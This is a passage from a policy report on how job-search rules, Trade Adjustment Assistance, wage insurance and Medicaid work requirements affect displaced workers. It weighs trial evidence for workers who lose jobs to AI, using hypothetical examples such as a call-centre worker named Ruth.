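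A later analysis, *Effects of Unemployment Insurance Work-Search Requirements* (Klepinger, Johnson and Joesch, 2002), estimates that requiring extra job-search contacts or verifying them shortened claims by about one week and reduced benefits by about $115 per claimant. Neither rule came with extra help, so the pressure itself must have shortened the claims, which makes Maryland the best test of monitoring.

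It is less clear that the pressure made people search harder. Klepinger and colleagues think it did, because people left the benefit sooner without ending up in worse-paid jobs. But the stricter rules had no detectable effect on employment or earnings. An extra week of work would be hard to detect, because it is only about 2 percent of a year's pay, but some claimants may instead have left because they decided the benefit was no longer worth the trouble.

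### Workers who lost their jobs for good

Ruth's employer won't call her back, so the results for permanent job losers matter most to her. Lachowska and colleagues looked separately at 679 such people in Tacoma. In the first year, those without the rule earned about $1,700 less than those under it, who averaged $9,651. Those without the rule also took 1.4 quarters longer to find work and stayed 1.7 quarters less with their first new employer. After the first year, their earnings were no longer reliably lower.

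If this is right, the rule helped people who might have been expected to suffer from being rushed into poor jobs, perhaps because a long gap in employment would have made them less attractive to employers. In a later version of the study, *Effects of the unemployment insurance work test on long-term employment outcomes*, Lachowska and colleagues add that the people the rule brought back into work tended to be lower-wage workers.

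The finding is weaker than it looks, however. Lachowska and colleagues enlarged the sample by combining the standard group with people who faced an earlier interview. With the standard group alone, the estimated delay in finding work shrank to one quarter and could have been due to chance, though the loss of earnings remained. The office also hadn't recorded why 1,105 claimants lost their jobs, and these people seem to have earned more without the rule, by about $1,260 in the second year. Some of them may have been permanent job losers too. The trial gives some reason to keep a search rule for people like Ruth, but another trial should test it before anyone relies on it.

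### Leaving when the letter arrives

In the mid-1990s, Kentucky began requiring claimants who seemed likely to use up their benefits to attend job-search services. A statistical model gave each claimant a score from 1 to 20, and local offices took the claimants with the highest scores first. When an office had too few places for everyone with the same score, a lottery decided who had to attend. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2003) compared 1,236 people who had to attend with 745 who did not.

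A letter told people in the first group that the law required them to take part and that they could lose their benefit if they didn't. About 13 percent of them stopped receiving the benefit after the first two weeks, compared with 4 percent of the others. By then the gap between the groups had reached three-quarters of its eventual peak, although few people could have received any services. Most of those referred to services were due to get only four to six hours of help.

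The group that had to attend spent 2.2 fewer weeks on benefit but received only $143 less, which is less than one week's benefit at the average payment of $168. Black and colleagues traced the mismatch to incomplete records of repeat claims and suspect that 2.2 weeks is too high. A reduction of about one week seems a safer estimate.

At least some of these people probably went to work. Earnings in the year after the claim were $1,054 higher in the group that had to attend, with most of the difference in the first six months. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of roughly $100 to a gain of roughly $2,200.

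A later trial in several states examined Reemployment and Eligibility Assessments, meetings at which staff check that claimants are looking for work and offer some help. Researchers designed the trial to separate the effect of the checks from that of the help. Abt Global's *Evaluating the Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program (REA)* found that the programme cut time on benefit by an average of 1.3 weeks and raised first-year earnings by an average of $465, or 2 percent. The reduction in time on benefit ranged from 0.5 weeks in Wisconsin to 1.7 in Indiana.

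Klerman and Saunders (2020), in *REA Impact Study Briefs*, attribute most of the effect to enforcing attendance at the meeting, some to the help, and little to checking whether people were still searching for work. About half of the fall in the number of people on benefit came from more people working, and the other half from people who had neither a benefit nor a job. Some of them may have had savings or a working spouse, but others may have missed the meeting for reasons unrelated to their search and lost money they needed.

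This doesn't contradict the Maryland result, because Maryland's heavier job-search duty applied every week. A single meeting gives staff only one chance to ask about job search, and they seldom find a breach. Klerman, Saunders and colleagues (2020) say in *Evaluation of Impacts of the Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment (REA) Program* that stronger enforcement and more intensive help should each be tested separately.

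### What the help adds

The claimants most like Ruth took part in a New Jersey trial in 1986 and 1987. They had to be at least 25, have worked for their last employer for at least three years, and have no date for returning to that job. Wandner reports that compulsory job-search help cut their time on benefit by about half a week. An added offer of training made no difference. Adding a cash bonus for finding work quickly, initially worth $1,644 on average, doubled the cut to about one week.

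Extra services also added little in Charleston, South Carolina. In 1983 the city's office enforced a rule that claimants register with the employment service before receiving a second payment. This step, the cheapest one tried, shortened claims by 0.5 weeks. Adding a placement interview raised the reduction to 0.6 weeks, and adding workshops raised it to nearly 0.8.

Nevada's program had a much larger effect. From July to December 2009, the state called a random group of claimants to a single meeting early in their claim. Staff reviewed each person's job search, then assessed their skills, drew up a search plan, helped with a CV and often referred them directly to employers. Wandner reports that these claimants spent 3.1 fewer weeks on benefit.

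Manoli, Michaelides and Patel (2018), in *Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance*, used tax records to follow unemployed workers in Nevada's job-search assistance program for eight years. In 2010 these workers were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have a job than the comparison group, about 70 percent of whom were employed. They earned $2,273 more that year and $18,879 more over the eight years, and homeowners among them were more likely to keep their homes. Leaving unemployment benefits sooner is unlikely on its own to produce gains that last this long, so the Nevada results are the best evidence that good advice can help people find better work.

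Even so, the trial can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the order to attend, because everyone called in faced both. Florida and Idaho held similar meetings in 2009 that offered less help and had smaller effects, of 1.7 and 1.1 weeks, but those states differed from Nevada in other ways. The long-run figures also depend on reweighting, which Manoli and colleagues used because Nevada's two groups already differed before the meetings. To make the groups match, they had to drop 48 percent of the comparison group and 26 percent of those called in.

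They also estimate that the programme reduced long-term employment for about 40 percent of people, mainly those who would otherwise have worked steadily. They suggest that advisers encouraged everyone to search more widely, which would help someone from a shrinking industry who knows little about other jobs but could distract someone whose skills are in demand. Ruth may be someone it would help. The 40 percent figure is very uncertain because it comes from a machine-learning method that predicts each person's gain or loss.

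### Do the rules push people into worse jobs?

In Kentucky, Black and colleagues found that people who had to attend services were 6 percentage points more likely to stop claiming and later start again, an increase of about a third, which suggests that some took jobs that didn't last. But their earnings from the third to the sixth quarter were about the same as the comparison group's. In Maryland, claimants who didn't have to report employer contacts later earned 4 percent more than those who did, perhaps because they had time to wait for a better job. The evidence on permanent job losers in Tacoma suggests the opposite.

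Britain's Restart programme called people to an interview after six months on benefit. A randomized evaluation by Dolton and O'Neill, described by Black and colleagues, found that many left benefit when the notice arrived, as in Kentucky. Wandner reports that a longer follow-up found better employment and higher earnings among people called in earlier. Restart therefore doesn't seem to have trapped people in poor jobs, but it combined pressure with advice and didn't test a quota of applications.

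Britain tightened its job-search requirements in 1996. Petrongolo, in *The Long-term Effects of Job Search Requirements*, explains that economic theory predicts such a change will leave more people with neither a job nor a benefit and lead those still searching to accept lower wages. The American multi-state trial supports the first prediction. The evidence on wages is too mixed to say that search rules generally damage later jobs, but the Maryland result is a reason not to dismiss the risk.

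### Cost per claimant

These programmes are cheap. The figures below are per claimant, in dollars of the time.

| Trial | Change in weeks on benefit | Benefit saved | Programme cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 1994–96 | −2.2, probably nearer −1 | $143 | $12, or $22 with set-up |
| Idaho, 2009 | −1.1 | $262 | $12 |
| Florida, 2009 | −1.7 | $395 | $54 |
| Nevada, 2009 | −3.1 | $873 | $201 |

Corson, Long and Nicholson (1985) reported in *Evaluation of the Charleston Claimant Placement and Work Test Demonstration* that the Charleston programme saved $46 to $56 per claimant after administrative costs. Similar meetings in Illinois in 2009 had no detectable effect, though the trial was small and interrupted. Klerman and colleagues warn that a careful comparison might show that some state programmes' costs exceed their benefits.

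Savings were probably larger in 2009 partly because benefits lasted longer. Nevadans could claim for up to 99 weeks, so an early exit could save far more than under the usual 26-week limit. The costs leave out the hours claimants spend following the rules. When someone stops claiming without having a job, the lower benefit bill only moves money from the claimant to the insurance fund, so it isn't a gain to society.

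### When an occupation stops hiring

The trials took place in both good and bad labour markets. Kentucky's economy was booming, while unemployment was about 8 percent in Tacoma and over 12 percent in Nevada, so high unemployment alone doesn't make these programmes useless. But even in a recession, employers usually replace some of the people who leave, and most claimants could presumably still find vacancies in their old occupations. None of the trials tested what happens when an occupation stops hiring for good.

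If AI does that to call centres, the suitable-work test will let Ruth hold out for jobs that no longer exist. She may still have to contact four or five new employers a week, which the strictest states require whether or not anyone local is hiring in her field, according to the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. She could meet that quota with applications written by AI. Calling her to a meeting might still get her off the benefit, but with few jobs available, she would be more likely to end up with no benefit and no wage, or to take a job that another applicant would have had.

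## Support reserved for one cause of job loss

Unemployment insurance covers most people whose employer ended their job, whatever the reason. Some governments have added support for people who lost work to one specific cause, and several proposals would do the same for workers displaced by AI. The main precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which the United States ran from 1962 to 2022 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It offered up to three years of income support to those who trained for new work. Workers admitted to the program seem to have earned more for several years afterwards, but the requirement that foreign competition caused the job loss excluded many others.

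### From petition to payment

A TAA claim began with a petition about a whole workplace. Under the rules in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Title 20*, any two workers from the same firm could file one, as could their union, employer or a public job centre. Petitioners had to describe what the firm made, estimate how many jobs were being lost, and explain why they blamed foreign trade for the losses. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found that groups of workers had filed 38 percent of petitions and employers 36 percent.

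An investigator at the department then looked for evidence on four points:

1. A significant share of the firm's workers had lost their jobs or were about to.
2. The firm's sales or production had fallen.
3. Imports of competing products had risen.
4. Those imports had "contributed importantly" to both the job losses and the fall in sales or production.

A separate route covered firms that had moved their work abroad. The investigator could send questionnaires to the firm and its customers, and could issue a subpoena if they didn't reply within 20 days. In one case at the U.S. Court of International Trade, the workers' claim depended partly on what their employer's main customer told the department. In 1998 the department asked this customer of a T-shirt factory whether it had been buying imports. The customer replied that it had not, and that the manufacturer had chosen to end the contract.

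Under *Title 19* of the U.S. Code, imports had to be an important cause of job loss for workers to qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), but other causes could matter more. Suppose a furniture factory lost customers to imports and installed robots in the same year. Its workers could qualify even if the robots explained most of the layoffs. If imports had stayed flat, the same workers would have received nothing from TAA, which didn't cover automation. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) point out in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of technology.

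The department typically decided within about 60 days. Approval covered everyone who lost a job at that workplace from up to a year before the petition until two years after the decision, regardless of who had filed. Each worker could choose a course with help from a job centre. TAA paid the fees and extended the worker's unemployment benefit to as much as three years in total, as long as they regularly proved they were enrolled. From 2001 to 2016, the median recipient got about $15,000 a year in extended benefit and $7,500 a year in training. TAA combined an eligibility condition (losing a job to trade) with a conduct condition (attending a course), although some recipients got a waiver from training.

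### How few people it reached

The original test, set by the 1962 law, was much stricter and required that imports resulting from trade agreements be the major cause of the job loss. According to Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in more than six years. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then applied the test more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. The mix of claims may also have changed, but such a steep drop suggests that the results of a test of cause depend heavily on who applies it.

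Even under the looser test, TAA failed to reach most of the workers hurt by Chinese imports in the 2000s. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from these imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Workers missed out at each stage. Petitions filed between 1974 and 2016 covered an estimated 8.2 million workers, and the department approved about 63 percent of them. An evaluation in the mid-2000s found that only 25 to 45 percent of workers who were offered TAA took it up. If that rate held for the whole period, then of every 100 workers covered by a petition, 63 were approved and 16 to 28 used TAA. Many others worked at places where nobody filed a petition. Hyman notes that news of an approval didn't necessarily reach everyone it covered, and the duty to train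 may have discouraged some people.

Workers could draw their 26 weeks of ordinary benefit during the 60-day wait, but a third of it might be gone before they knew whether they could afford a long course. Petitioners had up to a year after the layoff to file, so some workers could have run out of benefit before the investigation started.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was a small program that spent heavily on each worker. Hyman and colleagues put its spending from 2009 to 2022 at $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each, with less than $1 billion spent in any one year. Most of the money went to training and extended benefits.

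### What strict and lenient investigators reveal

The most widely cited evaluation, which the research firm Mathematica produced for the Labor Department in 2012, compared TAA recipients with similar unemployed people and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. But it followed people for only four years, and those who spent two of those years on a course finished in the worst job market in decades. Recipients may also have had poorer prospects than the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

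Hyman found a better comparison by using differences between investigators. Supervisors gave each petition to one investigator, and some investigators approved petitions much more readily than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of approval for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80 of every 100 petitions and a strict one approves 50 of a similar 100. If workers in the lenient investigator's cases go on to earn $1,500 a year more on average, the extra 30 approvals must account for the whole difference:

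effect of approval = $1,500 ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = $5,000 a year

The calculation assumes that the investigator affected workers' earnings only by approving or rejecting the petition. It also applies only to borderline cases, since every investigator would approve the clearest claims and reject the weakest.

Using records of about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that those who received TAA gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who did not receive it. Higher wages explained a third of the gain, and most of the rest came from spending more time in work. The yearly advantage shrank over time and was gone by the tenth year. Hyman calculated a return on the programme's cost of between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, and considered this a lower bound.

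The gains faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman suspects that the skills went out of date. The jobs people most often trained for between 2001 and 2007 support that suspicion: computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. AI can now do much of the work of office clerks and transcribing-machine operators, and a worker choosing a course today has even less idea which skills will last. But in areas with high unemployment, TAA made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market. Ruth, the call-centre worker, may need that sort of change.

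Hyman's comparison is more convincing than the 2012 one, and ten years is long enough for the benefits of training to appear. But the workers came mainly from stand-alone factories in rural areas, very different from an insurer's office. Approved workers also received money and a course at the same time, and were required to attend the course. Hyman attributes the lasting gains to the training rather than the cash, but we can't tell from the study whether people would have trained without being required to.

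### The lapse in 2022

Congress never made TAA permanent. It usually renewed the programme as part of a bargain over trade deals, and when those bargains broke down, TAA had few defenders. Unions called it "burial insurance" and cared more about keeping imports out. Conservatives thought it wasteful, and the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used the 2012 evaluation to argue that Congress should let it expire.

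Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) ended in two steps. In July 2021 its rules reverted to an older version that excluded most service workers, and on 1 July 2022 the Labor Department lost the power to approve new groups of workers. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program* (2025) reports that workers in groups already approved lost their entitlement if they were still in their jobs on that date, including about 1,900 at Electrolux in Tennessee. It also reports that 1,147 petitions covering some 192,000 workers were waiting by March 2025 for investigations that the department had no authority to carry out. Several of these petitions concerned call-centre operators, such as Teleperformance and TTEC.

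The U.S. Department of Labor shut its online filing system in May 2025 and says it can't issue decisions until further notice. The Trump administration has proposed closing the programme for good.

### Paying people who take a worse job

From 2009, TAA recipients aged 50 and over could choose wage insurance instead of training. It paid them half of the drop in their wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, if their new job paid no more than $50,000.

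Those limits would exclude many professionals. Daniel, the actuary, earned 96,000 a year. At 48 he is too young, and even at 50 he would get nothing if his new job paid 60,000. If it paid 48,000 he would qualify, but he would lose 96,000 in wages over the two years and the cap would limit his support to 10,000.

The work requirement is unusually easy to administer because the agency checks two wages and doesn't have to count applications or judge whether Ruth searched seriously. The two years start when she takes a job or when her unemployment insurance runs out, whichever comes first. She therefore has reason to hurry, since a long search can use up part of the supplement.

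A displaced worker who finds no job faces no sanction, but wage insurance pays her nothing, and for each further month without work after her unemployment insurance ends, she loses part of the supplement she might have received. Wage insurance can therefore replace a duty to search, but not the benefit people live on while they search.

### The comparison at age 50

Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to measure the effect. A worker who loses a job just after turning 50 should be much like one who loses it just before, except that only the first can fully use wage insurance. One complication is that disability insurance also becomes easier to get around 50, which may draw people out of work. So they made the same comparison among workers whose TAA petitions the department had rejected, and subtracted the result:

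effect of wage insurance = change at age 50 among approved workers − change at age 50 among rejected workers

Access to wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect on employment had disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the supplement. Workers just under the age limit earned an average of $68,630 over those four years. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner, as the first spell out of work was about three months shorter.

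Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people ended up in worse jobs. They also found no increase in moves to new industries, though supporters had hoped for one. They calculate that the government got back more in tax revenue and reduced benefit payments than it spent on the supplements.

These effects are surprisingly large for such a small scheme. About 30,000 people received a supplement between 2009 and 2021, and the average recipient got $5,600. TAA approved around 100,000 workers a year, so if a quarter of them were over 50, roughly one eligible worker in ten ever claimed. The $18,000 gain is an average over everyone eligible, so if only the claimants had benefited, each would have had to gain about $180,000 in four years, which is impossible at these wages.

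Hyman and colleagues argue that the prospect of a supplement makes people search harder, and that some then find jobs that pay too much to qualify for it. The estimate can be right only if this happens on a large scale. It seems more likely that wage insurance gets people back to work sooner but that the true gain is smaller than estimated. An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), also found higher employment in the short run, but suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects.

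The effects were no weaker in places with high unemployment, which is encouraging for workers hit by AI. But fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible. If a government covered every displaced worker, employers might offer lower wages, knowing the state would top them up, and recipients might take jobs that other people would have got.

### A deadline that few could meet

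Canada tested wage insurance in a randomized trial, the Earnings Supplement Project. According to Hyman and colleagues, organisers in five cities offered a random sample of workers 75 percent of their lost pay for two years, a higher rate than the American scheme's. Workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks to qualify.

The effects were modest. Few people used the supplement, and a follow-up survey found that the main obstacle was finding suitable full-time work in time. The sample was small, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

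The first American version also had a 26-week deadline and few claimants. Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project gave long-term welfare recipients a year to find full-time work and raised both employment and earnings. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were much poorer and their top-up didn't depend on a previous wage. Still, it suggests that a short deadline favors people who would have found work quickly anyway. Goldman Sachs found that displaced workers now take about five weeks longer to find a job, which makes a 26-week limit seem even harsher.

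Germany ran a similar scheme for people aged 50 and over, paying half of the lost wage in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Researchers told some of them about the scheme to test whether lack of awareness was limiting claims. Awareness rose, but claims barely increased, perhaps because workers had to apply before starting the new job.

### The AI Dividend

In March 2026 two American non-profits began paying up to $1,000 a month, through a programme called the AI Dividend, to a small group of people who had lost work to AI. What We Will, which campaigns for tech workers, runs the programme with the AI Commons Project, an offshoot of the Fund for Guaranteed Income. It covers lost pay and lost opportunities as well as lost jobs, so, unlike TAA, it can help a graduate who cannot find a job. De Boer's *Laid Off by AI?*, a news report on the launch, lists call-centre staff, copywriters,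 journalists and data annotators among the intended recipients.

Applicants fill in a survey about how AI has affected their work, and the organisers choose recipients from the answers. The process appears to rely on applicants' own accounts. This is quick and cheap, and it spares people from getting evidence from a former employer. A charity with a few dozen places can work this way because it has to turn most applicants down anyway. A government that owed the money to everyone who qualified would have much more reason to check applicants' accounts.

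Accounts of the scheme's size differ. BIEN (2026), an international network of basic income supporters, quotes the launch report on its website. That report gives 25 to 50 recipients, payments for a year, $300,000 in hand and a hope of distributing $3 million, raised mostly by pressing AI companies to contribute. Business Insider's *Tech Organizers Are Piloting a Basic Income Program for AI Job Losses*, from May, gives nearly 50 recipients and payments lasting six to twelve months, and presents the $3 million as settled. The initial $300,000 would pay 25 people $1,000 a month for a year, or 50 people for six months, and the rest of the planned $3 million depends on new donors.

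Nicholas Salazar, who heads the Fund for Guaranteed Income, told Business Insider that the scheme is "conditional" because it is aimed at workers displaced by AI. The launch report called it a "no-strings payment". Both can be right, because "conditional" refers to who is eligible and "no-strings" means that recipients have no duties. BIEN added a note that the scheme doesn't meet its definition of basic income, presumably because only a chosen group gets the money.

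The "no strings" description is accurate only if participants can skip the training and still be paid. Otherwise, the scheme has a conduct condition. It is unclear from the press accounts which is the case. According to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month*, Salazar describes the scheme as combining cash with reskilling. Participants get mentoring and work on projects they can show to employers. One of them, a former lorry driver who had applied for hundreds of tech jobs without success, is building a chatbot to guide newly unemployed people. He praised the structure and the company as well as the money.

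The scheme has no results yet, and its organisers plan to follow recipients through 2027. They may learn a lot about what these workers need, but not much about whether the money helps them find jobs. Even if the scheme had 50 recipients and 50 similar people chosen by lottery for comparison, a difference in employment of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Insurance against losing work to AI

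AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes permanent, national AI displacement insurance that would be compulsory for employees, freelancers and gig workers. The size and length of the benefit would depend on a worker's past earnings, chances of finding a job and need for retraining. The scheme would also offer counselling, job placement and courses, with no duty to use them.

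Companies that used more AI would pay more into the fund. People who received benefits and went on to earn more than $400,000 a year within five years would repay part of those benefits. Few displaced workers will ever earn that much, so the repayments would raise very little. The company contribution could raise a substantial amount, but the government would need a way to measure AI use, and the charge would also fall on firms that adopted AI without cutting jobs.

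The proposal includes no test for whether AI caused a particular layoff, and TAA's history suggests that such a test would largely determine who gets paid. In an earlier plan to extend TAA to automation, the Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of affected occupations and combine it with information from the worker or group applying.

Leibenluft doubts that governments should separate workers by cause of job loss. AI affects so many occupations that support for workers displaced by it might have to cover nearly everyone. Reserved support could also be unfair, because a well-paid professional replaced by AI might get generous help while a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason got much less. Leibenluft wants a higher minimum level of support for every displaced worker, with anything specific to AI as a supplement. President Nixon made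 a similar proposal in 1973, when he called for phasing out TAA in favour of better unemployment benefits for all.

The case for separate treatment is that some causes of job loss do more damage than others. Job losses from trade seem to have hurt people and places more than other layoffs did, because they were concentrated in particular towns. AI could concentrate job losses in particular occupations. If every insurer automates its calls within a few years, Ruth will have a harder time than someone whose employer simply went bankrupt. But a government could address this by giving longer support to anyone whose occupation is shrinking, so Ruth wouldn't have to prove why her own job ended.

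## American work requirements and the cost of checking them

Officials enforcing a work requirement must check whether each recipient is working, and keep checking for as long as the benefit lasts, whereas Trade Adjustment Assistance officials had to establish only once for each workplace why jobs had ended. In the 1990s, American trials found that compulsory programmes with courses and job-search help moved single mothers into work sooner but left them about as poor as before. More recent requirements, mostly without that help, have cut off many people, including many who were working, without detectably raising employment. In Georgia's programme, administration cost twice as much as the health care it provided.

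### Job search first or education first

Until 1996, poor American families with children could claim cash from Aid to Families with Dependent Children. Most of the adults on it were single mothers without jobs, and researchers ran many randomized trials of compulsory programmes to get them into work. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Evidence on the Impact of Work Requirements in Need-Tested Programs* (2018) summarises these trials for Congress. It draws mainly on the National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies, whose results resembled those of many other trials.

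This evaluation tested two programmes side by side in Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Riverside, California. The job-first programme sent mothers to a "job club", where they had classes and contacted employers under supervision. The education-first programme sent those without a high school diploma to basic education and the others to vocational courses. Mothers who didn't take part usually lost part of their benefit. The comparison group had neither the duty to take part nor the services, so these trials, like Turin's, can't separate the effects of the two.

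Both job-first and education-first programmes raised employment. The largest early gain was in Riverside, where the job-first programme raised employment among mothers without a diploma by almost 17 percentage points in the first year. The gains then shrank, mostly because mothers in the comparison group found jobs too. Some effects on employment and benefit receipt lasted five years, though not in Grand Rapids. The education-first programmes cost more and had not overtaken the job-first ones after five years.

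A programme in Portland, Oregon, had some of the largest effects on employment. Caseworkers there could offer a high school equivalency course to people likely to pass it, and participants could turn down a low-paid job to wait for a better one. This suggests that work requirements need not mean taking the first job available. But the evaluators didn't compare Portland's approach with a stricter one in the same city, and the local economy may have helped.

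The programmes did not make families much better off. A mother who earned $300 more a month but lost $300 in benefit had the same income as before. On average, the change in total income was too small to distinguish from zero, even over five years in Portland and Riverside. It is fair to call the programmes a success if welfare is meant to promote work, since more mothers worked and taxpayers paid less, but a disappointment if it is meant to reduce poverty.

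Unlike these mothers, Ruth worked steadily until her layoff. A programme that mainly speeds up entry into work does less for someone who would look for a job anyway. The trials also included only people already receiving benefits, so they couldn't show whether a work requirement deters people from applying.

### Topping up pay in Minnesota and Canada

The Minnesota Family Investment Program aimed to raise both employment and income. Under the old rules, a mother who took a job lost most of her benefit within months. The program let her keep more of it for longer, and required long-term recipients to join work-related activities unless they already worked enough hours. Its trial also included a group that got the better financial terms without the compulsory activities, which is rare in this field.

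The full programme raised employment among long-term recipients in the cities by about a third. The better financial terms accounted for most of the gain in income, but on their own they led mainly to part-time work and hardly raised earnings. Adding the compulsory activities produced more full-time work and higher earnings. This is some of the best evidence that a work requirement can add to the effect of a financial incentive, although the requirement came with services here too.

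The programme didn't reduce the number of families on assistance, because families kept part of the benefit when they worked. The Congressional Research Service found the same trade-off across several states. Programmes that topped up earnings could raise incomes, but the ones that did so didn't save the government money on benefits.

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project had no sanctions. Single parents on welfare had to work at least 30 hours a week to get its supplement, which covered half the gap between their earnings and a target set by the province. In British Columbia the target was initially C$37,000 a year, so someone earning C$15,000 received C$11,000. Parents who found full-time work within a year could collect the supplement for up to three years.

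Early in the second year, about 29 percent of parents offered the supplement worked full time, compared with 14 percent of the comparison group. Their incomes rose and fewer were poor. But only about a third ever collected the supplement. The employment gap had largely closed by the time the payments ended, as more of the comparison group found work. The supplement gave many families several better years, but it probably didn't change their long-term prospects much. Because the target didn't depend on past wages, Daniel, the actuary, would have got nothing from the scheme in a new job paying 48,000.

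### The food stamp time limit

The requirements that Congress and the states have added since then rest on weaker evidence, and none of the studies below is randomized. The oldest applies to SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food. Since 1996, many adults without dependent children have been able to get it for only three months in three years unless they work or train for about 80 hours a month. States don't have to offer them a training place, so someone who looks hard for a job and fails can still lose the benefit.

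Gray, Leive and colleagues (2023) studied the rule in Virginia when it applied only to people under 50, comparing people just below and just above that age. The time limit cut participation among people subject to it by about half, and homeless people were especially likely to drop out. It had no detectable effect on employment, and most versions of the analysis ruled out a gain of more than 2 percentage points. The estimates are for people near 50, who may find it harder than younger people to get a job at short notice.

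### Monthly reports in Arkansas

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to enforce a work requirement in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Medicaid isn't income support, but the state had to check the same things it would for a cash benefit. Unless they were exempt, adults aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on work, training, volunteering or similar activities, and report it online every month. They lost coverage if they missed the requirement in three months of a calendar year. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in April 2019. That was a quarter of those subject to the rule, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Pain But No Gain*.

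Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, surveyed low-income adults by phone in Arkansas and three nearby states. Their estimate rests on three comparisons:

effect of the rule = (change for Arkansans aged 30–49 − change for other ages in Arkansas) − (the same difference in the other states)

Subtracting the second difference removes any trend that affected people aged 30 to 49 everywhere. The share with Medicaid or a subsidised private plan fell by 13.2 percentage points, and the share with no insurance rose by 7.1. Employment didn't change detectably over eighteen months. Only 15 percent of people contacted took part, but *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025), which uses a national survey, also found that the uninsured share rose, by 4.4 points. Its estimated effect on employment was −0.7 points, which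 could easily be chance. It found no change in coverage among age groups and parents whom the rule didn't affect.

The lack of an employment effect is weaker evidence against compulsion than opponents of the rule often suggest. Sommers and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt, so at most 5 percent could have changed what they did. If the rule had moved half of those into work, employment would have risen by only 2.5 percentage points, which a phone survey could easily miss. The welfare-to-work trials found larger effects partly because most of the mothers in them had no job at the start.

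The 95 percent figure also suggests that most of the people who lost coverage had done nothing wrong. If fewer than 5 in 100 people were breaking the rule and 25 in 100 lost coverage, then at least 20 of those 25, or four in five, should have kept it. This estimate is rough because the 95 percent comes from what people told interviewers and some of the 18,000 would have left Medicaid anyway, but only a very large error would reverse the conclusion.

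### How people who were working lost coverage

A person who met the 80 hours could still fail to comply if she didn't know the rule existed, didn't realise it applied to her, couldn't get into the online account or entered her hours late. KFF Health News reports that a third of the people subject to the rule had heard nothing about it and that 44 percent weren't sure whether it covered them. For the first several months, they could report their hours only through a website, which closed at 9 p.m. every day. A fifth of them had no internet access and another fifth had only a slow connection.

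Most of the people removed from Medicaid had never sent in a report, which supporters of the policy could take as a sign that they no longer needed the coverage. Alex Azar, then the US health secretary, noted that only 1,452 of the 18,000 had reapplied and suggested that many had found jobs. The survey gives this some support, because the share without insurance rose by only about half as much as Medicaid coverage fell, so some people may have had another plan. But it found no clear increase in employer insurance. Over 70 percent of Arkansans surveyed in late 2019 also didn't know whether the policy was still running, and people who don't know they can return are unlikely to reapply.

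Among people aged 30 to 49 who had lost coverage in the previous year, half reported serious trouble paying medical debts and 64 percent had put off taking medicine because of the cost. Both rates were higher than among people who had stayed insured, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank that favours work requirements, found no significant change in health measures in Arkansas. The two results are compatible, since ten months may be too short for missed prescriptions to measurably affect a population's health. The institute also argues that a requirement would make Medicaid more affordable and direct it towards people who most need it. The Arkansas website was poorly suited to identifying those people, because who kept coverage depended partly on their internet connection.

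### Two dollars of administration for one of care

Georgia applied its requirement to people who did not yet have coverage. Pathways to Coverage, which opened in July 2023, offers Medicaid to adults below the poverty line if they show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. Applicants must meet the requirement in the month before they apply. According to *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare*, they must then prove they meet it for six months in a row before they can report once a year.

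Georgia expected 25,000 people to enrol in the first year, but only about 4,300 did. By August 2025 enrolment had reached 9,175, out of almost 250,000 people who might have been eligible. The Current (2025), a Georgia news organisation, blames the low enrolment on faults in the online system, too few staff and complicated paperwork. The effect on employment is hard to judge, because a programme that covers under 4 percent of its target group could hardly change the state's figures.

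The same article reports an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which monitors federal spending. From 2021 to spring 2025, Georgia spent $54.2 million on administration and $26.1 million on health care:

$54.2 million ÷ $26.1 million = $2.08 of administration per dollar of care

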